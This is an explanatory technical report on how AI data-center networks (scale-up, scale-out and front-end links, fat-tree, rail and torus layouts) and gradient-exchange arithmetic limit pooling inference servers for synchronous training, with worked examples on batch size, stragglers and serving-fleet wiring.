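# How data-center networks limit the use of inference servers for synchronous training

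## What networks connect the chips in an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use these chips to train models, which means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it performs well on a large body of data. They also use them for inference, or serving, which means running a finished model to answer users. Large models need more memory and computing power than one chip has, so chips must exchange data during both training and inference.

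A company that serves a popular model owns many AI chips, and in principle it could pool them for one large training run. Whether that would work depends partly on the network that connects them. The largest runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish one step before any starts the next, and every step includes an exchange of data. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes one such job at OpenAI that ran on about 75,000 GPUs over a network designed for such jobs. A serving fleet with the same number of chips may consist of separate groups, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them.

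### From one chip to another

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) divides the wiring of a data center into three networks. The scale-up network connects the accelerators within a pod, which is a group of accelerators joined by fast links. The scale-out network connects accelerators in different pods. The front-end network connects servers to storage, ordinary computers and the outside world. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft similarly distinguishes a back-end network that keeps accelerators synchronized from a front-end network that brings them user data and training data.

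NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, is a pod of 72 GPUs in one rack. The GPUs send data to each other through a switch in the rack over NVLink, the company's scale-up technology. NVIDIA gives the speed as 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU, counting both directions. Network engineers usually count bits, at eight to the byte, and only one direction, which gives 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s). Every GPU in the rack can reach every other at this rate, and software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

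To reach a GPU in another pod, data goes through a network card, along a cable and through one or more switches in the scale-out network, which is usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. A Rubin GPU has 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, a ninth of its scale-up bandwidth. The table compares this with older machines, using figures from *Chip Specifications*, a list kept by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

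| Machine | GPUs per pod | Scale-up, one way, per GPU | Scale-out, one way, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 8 | 3.6 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 9:1 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 18:1 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 9:1 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 14.4 Tb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 9:1 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 4.3 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 11:1 |

Google's pods are much larger than NVIDIA's racks. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a maximum pod size of 9,600 chips for the TPU 8t, which Google designed for training, and 1,152 for the TPU 8i, which it designed mainly for serving. A job of several thousand chips that would span a hundred NVIDIA racks may therefore fit in one TPU 8t pod. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* lists 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth for each TPU 8i. Each TPU 8t has 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s)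 of bandwidth between pods, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*.

Data can also travel between pods over the front-end network, but the accelerators share much less bandwidth there than on the scale-out network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for clusters of eight-GPU Rubin servers, gives each server one 800 Gb/s front-end card for all eight GPUs. Farther up the front-end network, the storage switches for a block of 576 GPUs can send 38.4 Tb/s onward, or 67 Gb/s per GPU. Each GPU also has its own 800 Gb/s port on the scale-out network, which is twelve times that 67 Gb/s.

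The last case is a GPU in another building. NVIDIA uses the term scale-across for connections between sites more than 500 meters apart, whether on one campus or in different states. DIGITIMES, a technology news and research company, reports that large cloud companies are spreading GPU clusters over buildings 2 to 20 kilometers apart, with optical links that are moving to 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s each. Thousands of accelerators may share these links. If 100 links of 800 Gb/s joined two buildings with 10,000 accelerators each, each accelerator's share would be 8 Gb/s. Each kilometer of fiber also adds about five microseconds of delay. At Google this traffic runs over the front-end network, which Siman-Tov and Singh say the company also uses to join several sites for very large training runs. A front-end network can therefore be useful for training if it is built with enough capacity.

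### What a training step sends

A training step starts with a batch of text. The accelerators run the batch through the model one layer at a time, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called activations. The accelerators then compare the model's predictions with the real text and work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which has one number for each parameter showing how a small change in that parameter would change the error. The training program uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step begins.

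None of these quantities has to cross a network until the work spans several chips, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on how text becomes network traffic. How engineers divide the work then determines which quantities must cross it.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups compute different gradients because their shares contain different text, so they must combine the gradients before updating the model. They do this once per step with an all-reduce of the whole gradient, an operation that sums the data held by many accelerators and gives each of them the result. Much of this communication can overlap with computation, since the gradients of the last layers are ready while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. Communication that doesn't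 overlap with computation is called exposed communication, and it makes the step longer.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of a model on different groups of accelerators. In the forward pass, each group sends its activations to the next group. In the backward pass, each group returns the gradients for those activations to the group before it. Each group exchanges data only with its neighbors.

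Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several chips, each of which holds a slice of a matrix and computes part of the result. The chips must combine these parts within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and they usually cannot start the next step until they have done so.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In these models, a layer contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Every chip may therefore have to send tokens to every other chip and then receive the results. This pattern, called all-to-all, produces bursts of traffic whose destinations depend on the text.

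Large training runs combine all four kinds of parallelism. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025), an account of a training run by the AI company Zyphra, describes the usual division: tensor and expert parallelism, which exchange the most data, stay on the fast links inside a server or rack, while data and pipeline parallelism use the network between servers or racks. In every case, the slowest transfer limits the speed. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) notes that one step can involve many millions of transfers, and that a single late one can leave GPUs idle across the whole job.

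### Why a server may lack a scale-out network

Serving produces no gradients, so copies of a model that answer different users don't need to combine results or wait for each other. If a copy fits inside one pod, its tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic stays on the scale-up network. The pod's remaining traffic is modest, and the front-end network can carry all of it: requests, answers, and occasional loads of new parameters from storage. An owner who expects to use the machines only for serving can therefore omit the scale-out network.

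This is physically possible because the two networks often use different hardware. Each server in Zyphra's cluster has eight 400 Gb/s network cards, one per GPU, for training traffic. A separate card, at about 200 Gb/s, connects the server to other switches for storage and management traffic. Without the eight training cards, the server could still start, load a model and answer requests, but with about a sixteenth of the outward bandwidth.

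*RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a cheaper training network, estimates that a three-layer network with 800 Gb/s per GPU adds 21.9% to the price of a $3 million GB200 NVL72 rack. The percentage depends on the paper's assumed prices of $40,000 for a switch and $2,000 for an optical cable with its transceivers. A smaller cluster would need only two layers, which would cost less.

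Some serving also sends traffic between pods. This traffic grows when an operator spreads one very large model over several pods or moves a user's stored context from one machine to another. Siman-Tov and Singh present Google's new scale-out network, Virgo, as suited to distributed serving as well as training. Each fleet therefore has to be checked for a scale-out network, because the label "inference" is not enough to tell whether it has one.

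### Switches, layers and oversubscription

A switch takes in data at one port and sends it out at another. A switch's radix is its number of ports. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, which its maker can divide into fewer fast ports or more slow ones. For example, a 51.2 Tb/s chip can have 64 ports of 800 Gb/s or 512 ports of 100 Gb/s. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch chip handles 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch has 144 ports of that speed.

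One switch with *r* ports can join *r* endpoints, an endpoint being a port on an accelerator's network card. Joining more takes layers. The switches of the first layer, or leaf switches, connect to the machines below and to a second layer of spine switches above. A network is non-blocking if all the machines can send at full speed at the same time without running short of capacity inside it, and this requirement limits its size:

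1. A leaf switch must be able to send upward as much as it receives from below, so it uses *r*/2 ports for machines and *r*/2 for spine switches.
2. A spine switch needs a link to every leaf switch. It has *r* ports, so there can be at most *r* leaf switches.
3. With *r* leaf switches and *r*/2 machines on each, the network joins at most *r* × *r*/2 = *r*²/2 endpoints.

The limit is 2,048 endpoints with 64-port switches, 8,192 with 128-port switches, and 10,368 with 144-port switches. NVIDIA lists the last figure in its Quantum-X800 datasheet. A third layer raises the limit to *r*³/4, or 65,536 endpoints with 64-port switches, but it requires more switches and cables, and the longest path crosses five switches instead of three.

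To get around this limit, Araujo and colleagues split each GPU's 800 Gb/s network card into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connected each port to a different network, or plane. They wanted to connect more than 100,000 GPUs using switches that have only 64 ports at 800 Gb/s. At 100 Gb/s the same switches have 512 ports, so each plane can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs with two layers of switches. The design needs two thirds of the optical parts and three fifths of the switches of a three-layer network. It also needs a new protocol, because older ones send each transfer along a single path and would use only one plane at a time. OpenAI and its partners wrote one that spreads the packets of a transfer over hundreds of paths.

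The same arithmetic explains the network sizes NVIDIA presented at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, for Rubin GPUs with 1.6 Tb/s each. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports about 2,000 endpoints for a conventional cloud layout, 8,000 GPUs for a layout with four parallel networks, and 512,000 for one that also splits each card into eight ports of 200 Gb/s. With 64 ports per switch, *r*²/2 is 2,048, so four networks serve 8,192 GPUs. With 512 ports per switch, four networks serve 524,288. The rule therefore limits the size of a single two-layer network at a given port speed, but a cluster can contain several such networks.

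An owner can cut the cost of a network by oversubscribing it, which means giving each leaf switch less bandwidth to the spine than to its machines. For example, a leaf switch with 64 ports might use 56 for machines and 8 for the spine, an oversubscription of 7:1. When all 56 machines send through the spine at once, each gets a seventh of its full rate, but machines on the same leaf switch still reach each other at full speed. The network can now connect 3,584 machines using 8 spine switches, while the non-blocking version connects 2,048 using 32. This appeals to owners whose machines seldom all send at once. The storage network in NVIDIA's Rubin design is mildly oversubscribed, at 1.5:1.

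Bisection bandwidth measures the same property for a whole network. It is the amount of traffic that can cross at once between two equal halves of the machines, when they are divided where capacity is lowest. In a non-blocking network, every machine can send across the divide at its full rate. With 7:1 oversubscription, the total falls to a seventh of that. Google's Virgo network connects 134,000 TPU 8t chips in two layers, with up to 47 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth. That is about 350 Gb/s per chip, close to the full rate of 400 Gb/s.

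### Four common layouts

**Fat-tree.** The layered network described above is a fat-tree, or Clos network, after the telephone engineer Charles Clos. It offers many paths between any two machines on different leaf switches, so traffic can go around a broken link. A non-blocking fat-tree also lets the operator place a job on whichever machines are free. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*, add that the builder can choose the bandwidth freely, from non-blocking to heavily oversubscribed. The drawback is cost, since each added layer needs more switches and optical parts and uses more power.

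In a **rail-optimized** network, the first GPU of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on. The GPUs that share a leaf switch form a rail. In NVIDIA's Rubin design, 72 servers with eight GPUs each form eight rails, and any GPU is one switch away from the 71 others on its rail. This suits gradient traffic because the GPUs that must combine their gradients can be on the same rail. Data bound for a different rail can first move over the scale-up network to the GPU on that rail in its own server and leave from there (Feng et al.). The spine then carries less traffic and can be smaller. However, performance depends on software that takes the rails into account when placing work, and every server needs cables to several leaf switches.

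A **rail-only** network removes the connections between rails. In Zyphra's cluster, for example, each leaf switch has four spine switches of its own, which link it to its counterparts in other groups of 30 servers. Anthony and colleagues chose this layout to save on switches and simplify the wiring, accepting fewer alternative paths and slightly lower performance when traffic crosses between rails. They used the network to train a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters. That model is small by current standards and did not need its experts spread over many servers, which would create the kind of traffic that tests a rail-only network hardest.

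**Torus.** In a torus, each chip connects directly to its neighbors in a grid, with no packet switches between them. The edges of the grid wrap around, so every row is a ring. In three dimensions, each chip has six links. Google builds its training pods this way and connects blocks of the grid through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another. The layout is cheap for its bandwidth and suits pipeline traffic and ring-shaped all-reduce operations, in which each chip sends only to the next. It is poor at carrying data between distant chips. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Bisection bandwidth is also low. Cutting that torus in half across its long side severs 64 rings in two places each, so only 128 links connect the two halves of 512 chips, or a quarter of a link for each chip in a half.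 Doubling every side of the torus would halve that ratio.

How much this matters depends on the traffic. McClure and colleagues calculated how long the main operations take on a three-layer fat-tree and on a three-dimensional torus whose links run at half the speed of the fat-tree's, about the ratio in recent hardware. The fat-tree completed an all-reduce faster at most sizes. For all-to-all traffic, the torus was faster only below about 50 chips. The torus was faster at every size for all-gather, in which each chip collects the data of all the others, because a chip with six links can receive more at once than a chip with one. They left out congestion and modeled each layout alone, whereas builders normally combine them. Google's newest machines have a torus inside each TPU 8t pod and a two-layer switched network between the pods. In the TPU 8i, tokens must often reach distant experts quickly,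 so Google replaced the torus with a more densely connected layout that cuts the longest route from 16 hops to seven.

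## How much data must pods exchange in each training step?

Pods that train by data parallelism combine their gradients once per step over the scale-out network. The chips can in principle compute during this exchange without losing time, but they have to wait if it takes longer than the step's computation.

### The traffic

In their tutorial, Avesani and colleagues give the size of the gradient as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. A pod therefore has the same amount to send whether it has processed a thousand tokens or a million. They distinguish this payload from the network traffic, which also depends on how the machines carry out the all-reduce.

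If each pod simply sent its whole gradient to every other pod, then with 144 pods each would send 143 gradients. The usual method for large gradients needs far less. Suppose that there are *n* pods and that the gradient takes up *G* bytes:

1. The software cuts the gradient into *n* equal pieces and assigns one piece to each pod.
2. Every pod sends away the *n* − 1 pieces assigned to other pods. It receives the other pods' versions of its own piece and adds them up. This half of the operation is a reduce-scatter, and each pod sends (*n* − 1)/*n* × *G* bytes.
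3. Every pod sends its finished sum to the *n* − 1 others, which takes another (*n* − 1)/*n* × *G* bytes. This half is an all-gather.

Each pod therefore sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *G* bytes per step. That is *G* for two pods, 1.5 *G* for four and 1.99 *G* for 144, so beyond a few dozen pods the figure hardly changes. Network links carry data in both directions at once, which means that receiving adds no time. This gives the first formula:

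**exchange time = 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × *G* ÷ the pod's outgoing bandwidth**

Switches that summed the gradients could roughly halve the traffic, because each pod would send its gradient once and receive the sum once. The calculations below assume ordinary switches.

### The computation

The second formula gives the time the chips need for their arithmetic:

**compute time = 6 × active parameters × tokens per pod ÷ the pod's achieved arithmetic rate**

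The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter and token. The forward pass needs two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass needs about four, since it computes gradients for both the parameters and the activations. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standard approximation. It leaves out the operations that compare a text's tokens with one another, which become significant for very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, i.e. those that a given token passes through.

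The achieved rate is the chips' peak rate times their utilization, the share of the peak that they reach in practice.

### An example with full bandwidth

The following example has the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The pods resemble NVIDIA's GB200 racks.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active per token |
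| Gradient | 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, 1.34 TB in total |
| Accelerators | 144 pods of 72, or 10,368 |
| Batch | 60 million tokens per step |
| Peak arithmetic rate | 2.25 PFLOP/s (2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) per chip |
| Utilization | 40% |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 400 Gb/s per chip |

Each pod processes 60 million ÷ 144 ≈ 417,000 tokens, which takes 6 × 37 billion × 417,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Its 72 chips together achieve 72 × 2.25 × 0.4 ≈ 65 PFLOP/s, so the computation takes about 1.4 s.

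In the exchange, each pod sends 1.99 × 1.34 ≈ 2.67 TB. Its 72 network cards together send 28.8 Tb/s, or 3.6 TB/s, so the exchange takes about 0.74 s, roughly half as long as the computation.

The exchange can also overlap with computation. The backward pass takes about 0.95 s, two thirds of the computing time, and produces gradients from the last layer to the first. The reduce-scatter needs 0.37 s and can run during that pass. The all-gather needs another 0.37 s and can run during the next forward pass, which lasts 0.48 s. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's training software works this way. Each GPU updates its own share of the parameters, and the software then gathers the new values layer by layer during the forward pass.

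In practice, some communication would not overlap with computation. The gradients of the first layers are computed last, when little computation is left to overlap with their transfer. If a pod processes its tokens in several portions, the gradient sums are complete only during the last portion, which leaves less time to transfer them. In the worst case, with no overlap, the step would take 1.43 + 0.74 = 2.17 s and the chips would be idle for a third of it.

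The margin also depends on the assumed gradient precision and chip utilization. Gradients with 32 bits would double the exchange to 1.48 s, slightly longer than the computation. The example's 40% utilization is close to the 38% that *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. But that 38% is an average over whole steps, including waiting, so utilization was higher while the chips were computing. At 60% utilization, the computation in the example would take only 0.95 s, which would narrow the margin on the same network.

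### Latency and layout

The 0.74 s figure also depends on every pod being able to use its full outgoing bandwidth throughout the exchange. A model by McClure and colleagues can be used to check this. It calculates the time for a transfer by adding a latency for each link crossed, the message size divided by the bandwidth, and a small allowance for adding numbers. The default values are 1 microsecond per link, 400 Gb/s of bandwidth, one picosecond per byte added and messages of 100 MB. Their fat-tree network has three layers of 128-port switches.

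In the table, *m* is the message size, *n* the number of machines, α the latency per link, β the time to send one byte and γ the time to add one. In the fat-tree, a message crosses *h* links, where *h* is two, four or six depending on how far apart the machines are. The torus is three-dimensional with *L* chips along each side.

| Operation | Fat-tree | Torus |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | log₂*n* × (*h*α + β*m* + γ*m*) | (3*L*/2) × (α + β*m*) + log₂*n* × γ*m* |
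| All-gather | *h*α + β*m*(*n* − 1) | (3*L*/2) × α + β*m*(*n* − 1)/6 |
| All-to-all | *h*α + β*m*(*n* − 1) | (3*L*/2) × α + β*m*(*n* − 1) × *L*/8 |

The all-gather formula divides by 6 because each torus chip has six links. In an all-to-all exchange, each message occupies more links as the torus grows, which explains the factor *L*/8. With equal link speeds, the torus is the slower network once its sides are longer than eight chips, i.e. above 512 chips.

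For DeepSeek-V3, McClure and colleagues calculate that an all-to-all exchange among 64 chips takes 35 milliseconds on the fat-tree and 282 milliseconds on a torus where the 64 chips form a single ring. Placing the chips in a compact square reduces the torus time to 184 milliseconds but triples the time for passing activations between pipeline stages, from 26 to 78 milliseconds.

Their all-reduce formula does not suit the example above. It is for a method in which machines exchange the whole message in pairs, so each machine sends it log₂*n* times. In the example, each chip is responsible for a 72nd of the gradient, or 18.6 GB, which takes 0.37 s to send once. Sending it log₂144 ≈ 7.2 times would take 2.7 s instead of 0.74 s. McClure and colleagues note that a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather can be faster when bandwidth dominates, but they do not analyze this variant separately. Bandwidth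 dominates here, since even a few hundred rounds of six microseconds each would add only about two milliseconds, so the example can ignore latency within a building.

The placement results matter more for a company that wants to pool whichever serving machines are free. In a fat-tree without oversubscription, a poor choice of machines adds at most four microseconds of latency and doesn't reduce bandwidth. In a three-dimensional torus, scattering a job at random triples the latency of every operation and the transmission time of all-to-all exchanges. These results come from formulas, not measurements, and leave out rail-optimized networks. They support the 0.74 s figure only for a scale-out network that is actually non-blocking.

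### More pods with the same batch

Suppose the company now adds pods to finish sooner but keeps the batch at 60 million tokens. Each pod then processes fewer tokens, but its gradient stays the same size. With 1,440 pods, or 103,680 chips, each pod processes about 42,000 tokens in 0.14 s, while the exchange still takes 0.75 s.

| Pods | Chips | Compute time | Exchange time | Shortest possible step | Speed |
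|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 10,368 | 1.43 s | 0.74 s | 1.43 s | 1 |
| 276 | 19,872 | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 1.9 |
| 720 | 51,840 | 0.29 s | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 1.9 |
| 1,440 | 103,680 | 0.14 s | 0.75 s | 0.75 s | 1.9 |

Even with perfect overlap, using ten times as many chips makes training only 1.9 times as fast, and the chips compute only 19% of the time. Adding pods beyond the first 132 extra ones doesn't make training any faster.

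The general relation follows from dividing one formula by the other. For a large number of pods,

**exchange time ÷ compute time ≈ *G* × *n* × *R* ÷ (3 × *A* × *B* × *W*)**

where *R* is a pod's achieved arithmetic rate, *A* the number of active parameters, *B* the batch in tokens and *W* a pod's outgoing bandwidth. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of pods. It reaches 1 at about 276 pods in the example, when each pod has about 218,000 tokens per step. The break-even point is also proportional to the bandwidth, so with a tenth of the bandwidth it would fall to about 28 pods.

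Karfakis and colleagues found the same kind of threshold with RAPID-LLM, a simulator that predicts training times from descriptions of the model, chips and network. They simulated Llama 3.1 405B on A100 GPUs with a fixed batch of 64 sequences of about 33,000 tokens each, and searched for the best way to divide the work at every cluster size. Halving the network bandwidth from 400 to 200 gigabytes per second per server made no difference to training time up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 GPUs it made training take 1.64 times as long. The simulator's predictions differed from published measurements by 10% on average, so the overall pattern is credible, but the exact threshold is specific to that model, batch and network.

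### Why sparse models are harder on the network

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse, meaning that each token uses only a few of the experts. This reduces computation but not gradient traffic. A single token passes through 37 billion parameters, but different tokens go to different experts, and each pod processes hundreds of thousands of tokens per step. Khona and colleagues describe a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. If the work is evenly distributed, each expert processes about 3% of the tokens. For a pod in the example, this would be about 13,000 tokens per expert, so every expert has a gradient that the pods must combine.

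The exchange time therefore grows with all 671 billion parameters, while the compute time grows only with the 37 billion active ones. A dense model of the same size, in which every token uses every parameter, would have the same exchange time of 0.74 s but a compute time of 26 s. Its exchange would take 3% as long as its computation, compared with 52% for the sparse model. Its training could spread over about 5,000 pods before the exchange took as long as the computation.

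The sparse model is still much cheaper to train because it needs an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token, but its developer benefits less from adding pods. Applying results for dense models, including Llama 405B, to sparse models of the same total size therefore understates how much the network limits training.

### What limits the batch

With a larger batch of 600 million tokens per step, each of the 1,440 pods would again compute for 1.43 s, which is more than enough time for the exchange. But the larger the batch, the less each additional token improves the model.

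The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate much better, and the model needs about half as many steps. Once the estimate is already good, further tokens mostly repeat what the others have shown. The critical batch size, *B*crit, marks the transition. As Bergsma and colleagues set out, the number of training tokens *D* needed to reach a given quality with batch size *B* is approximately

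***D* = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)**

where *D*min is the number needed with very small batches. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. Far above it, the data needed grows almost in proportion to the batch, and the number of steps hardly falls.

Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. They cite a similar result from Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, who measured the batch size at which a model with 302 million parameters needed 20% more data than the minimum. Zhang's group put this batch size at 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens.

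For a run of 15 trillion tokens, that formula gives a batch of 36 million tokens. If a batch of that size needs 20% more data than the minimum, *B*crit is about 180 million. The example's batch of 60 million would then need about a third more data than the minimum, and a batch of 600 million would need 4.4 times the minimum. With 1,440 pods, the fastest run would use a batch of about 310 million tokens, the smallest that keeps the chips busy for as long as the exchange takes. It would need about twice as much data as a run with 60 million tokens per step, and it would finish 4.8 times as fast as on 144 pods. That is much better than 1.9 times, but still less than half of the tenfold gain in chips. These figures are only rough, because the calculation extrapolates a long way from a small dense model.

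Other recent work puts the useful batch size lower, at least with AdamW, the optimizer that most developers have used to turn gradients into parameter updates. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula to published runs of dense models and found a best batch of 0.667 × *D*^0.566 tokens, which is 19 million for *D* = 15 trillion. Batches of about 10 to 38 million tokens, roughly a factor of four, would waste at most 5% of the computation. Schaipp warns that the formula may not hold for other training set-ups, particularly those with a different optimizer.

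In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit at different stages of a run. They took saved copies of two models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and recorded the largest batch that did not noticeably harm the result. For both models, the limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). They chose a short test to be cautious, and a longer one might have let larger batches catch up.

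In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) question the formula. Many developers now hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of a run. Under this schedule, models with larger batches at first needed more data to reach a given quality but later needed less, a reversal that the standard formula does not allow for. Zhou and colleagues replace the critical batch size with a minimum and an optimal batch size, both of which rise as the model improves. Their fits used models of up to 1 billion parameters and batches of up to 7.5 million tokens, so they do not establish the optimal batch size for a run like the one in the example.

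The strongest evidence for large batches comes from newer optimizers. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon and SOAP use the structure of whole matrices of parameters. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, report that Muon and SOAP remained stable and kept their quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, and that AdamW did worse with such batches. In one test, they trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. AdamW reached an average coding score of 62.2 with 25 million tokens per step, while Muon reached 63.7 with 50 million and 61.9 with 75 million.

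Sparse models may also tolerate larger batches. Khona and colleagues point out that the experts often hold more than 90% of the parameters, and that each expert processes only a small share of the batch. With 60 million tokens and 8 of 256 experts per token, an expert processes about 1.9 million tokens on average. The remaining parameters process all 60 million and cause the difficulty for the optimizer. Sparsity therefore eases the problem described in the previous section but does not remove it.

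A batch of 60 million tokens is therefore plausible for a large sparse model with a modern optimizer, while 600 million is six times the largest batch in these experiments. The batch also has to start small. Khona and colleagues began their large-batch runs with 2 million tokens and doubled the batch in stages, and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the batch from 8 to 32 million tokens after the first 200 billion tokens. With 2 million tokens per step, the example's 144 pods would compute for 0.05 s and then wait 0.74 s for the exchange. An operator might start with fewer pods and add the rest as the batch grows.

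### How one slow link delays every pod

The formulas so far treat all pods as equal. But in synchronous training, every pod waits for the slowest machine or link, called a straggler.

Suppose one of the 144 pods computes 10% more slowly than the others, perhaps because its chips are too hot. The step then takes 1.57 s instead of 1.43 s, and all 10,368 chips lose the extra 0.14 s. Without synchronization, the loss would be 10% of one pod's throughput, or 0.07% of the total.

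A slow network link does not delay training as long as the exchange takes no longer than the computation it overlaps with. If one pod has half its normal bandwidth, its exchange takes 1.48 s, slightly longer than the computation. With a quarter of the bandwidth, it takes almost 3 s, and the whole job runs at half speed. If each chip sends its own 72nd of the gradient, a single network card that drops from 400 to 100 Gb/s can have the same effect, because every pod waits 3 s for that card. The pod has lost only 1% of its total bandwidth, so software that moved the excess data over the scale-up network to the other 71 cards could avoid nearly all the delay.

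Larger jobs are more likely to have a straggler in any given step. If each pod independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being slow in a given step, at least one pod is slow in 13% of steps with 144 pods and 76% of steps with 1,440.

Karfakis and colleagues simulated the effect of a single bad link on the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 96 A100 GPUs. They placed the fault on each link of one part of the network in turn and tried six ways of dividing the work:

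| Fault on one link | Average slowdown in the worst of the six divisions |
|---|---|
| Loses 25% of its bandwidth | 1.8% |
| Loses 75% of its bandwidth | 34.8% |
| Fails completely | 9.1% |

A link that failed completely slowed training less than one that lost three quarters of its bandwidth, because the simulated network routed traffic around a dead link but kept using a slow one. Divisions of the work that relied on frequent, heavy exchanges within layers slowed the most. With the 75% loss, the division that was fastest on a healthy network was, in the median case, 4.9% slower than one that used more pipeline parallelism. These figures are for a small torus whose links carry much more frequent traffic than one gradient exchange per step, so they do not apply directly to links between pods.

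Faults are common enough to affect training. Karfakis and colleagues cite Meta's report of more than 400 unexpected interruptions during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, nearly half of them due to hardware or infrastructure. A slow link is harder to notice than an interruption because the job keeps running. If the operator finds that a pod is persistently slow, giving it fewer tokens helps when its chips are the cause. It doesn't help when the link is the cause, because the gradient stays the same size, and it can then be better to remove the pod. Removing one of 144 pods reduces computing power by 0.7%, a far smaller loss than waiting for that pod at every step, unless the training method lets the pods synchronize less often.

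## How are serving fleets wired?

The example in the last section gave every chip 400 Gb/s of bandwidth to other pods. Some serving machines have far less, and some have as much as a training cluster. The bandwidth an owner installs depends largely on how the machines divide the work of answering users, and that division has changed as models have grown.

### Independent copies of a model

The simplest way to serve a model is to load a full copy onto each machine and send each request to a copy with room for it. The copies exchange no data, and the text going in and out uses very little bandwidth. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured up to about 9,000 tokens per second per chip on Google's Ironwood TPU and NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The test model, a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3.5 397B, processed about eight prompt tokens for each token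 it generated. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 9,000 tokens per second is 36 kilobytes per second, or 0.3 megabits per second (Mb/s). A 400 Gb/s network card could carry more than a million times as much.

NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, a guide that covers servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, lists the scale-out network as optional for owners who only want to run inference. One of these GPUs can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Splitting a model that fits on one GPU lowers the output per GPU, so running a separate copy on each is better. Every server still has two 200 Gb/s ports for storage, management and user traffic. NVIDIA puts the storage throughput at up to 40 gigabytes per second per server, which would load an 80 GB model in two seconds. In a server with eight GPUs, the two ports would give each GPU at most 50 Gb/s.

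The largest models do not fit on one GPU, but a copy may fit in a rack of 72, so a fleet of such racks could consist of small, almost isolated pods. Two newer ways of serving models make that design less attractive.

### Experts on many chips

Mixture-of-experts models run more efficiently on larger groups of chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, routes tokens among 256 experts in each sparse layer. Each chip holds 32 experts per layer if the operator spreads them over 8 chips, but only four if the operator uses 64. A chip must read an expert's parameters from memory before using it. In a larger group, more users' tokens reach each expert at the same time, so each read serves more tokens.

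The price is communication in every sparse layer. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Google's serving software handles it on a small group of chips:

1. Each chip computes attention, the operation that relates a token to earlier ones, for its own users' requests.
2. The chips share their tokens' activations and the router's choices of experts in an all-gather.
3. Each chip runs the experts it holds on the tokens that need them.
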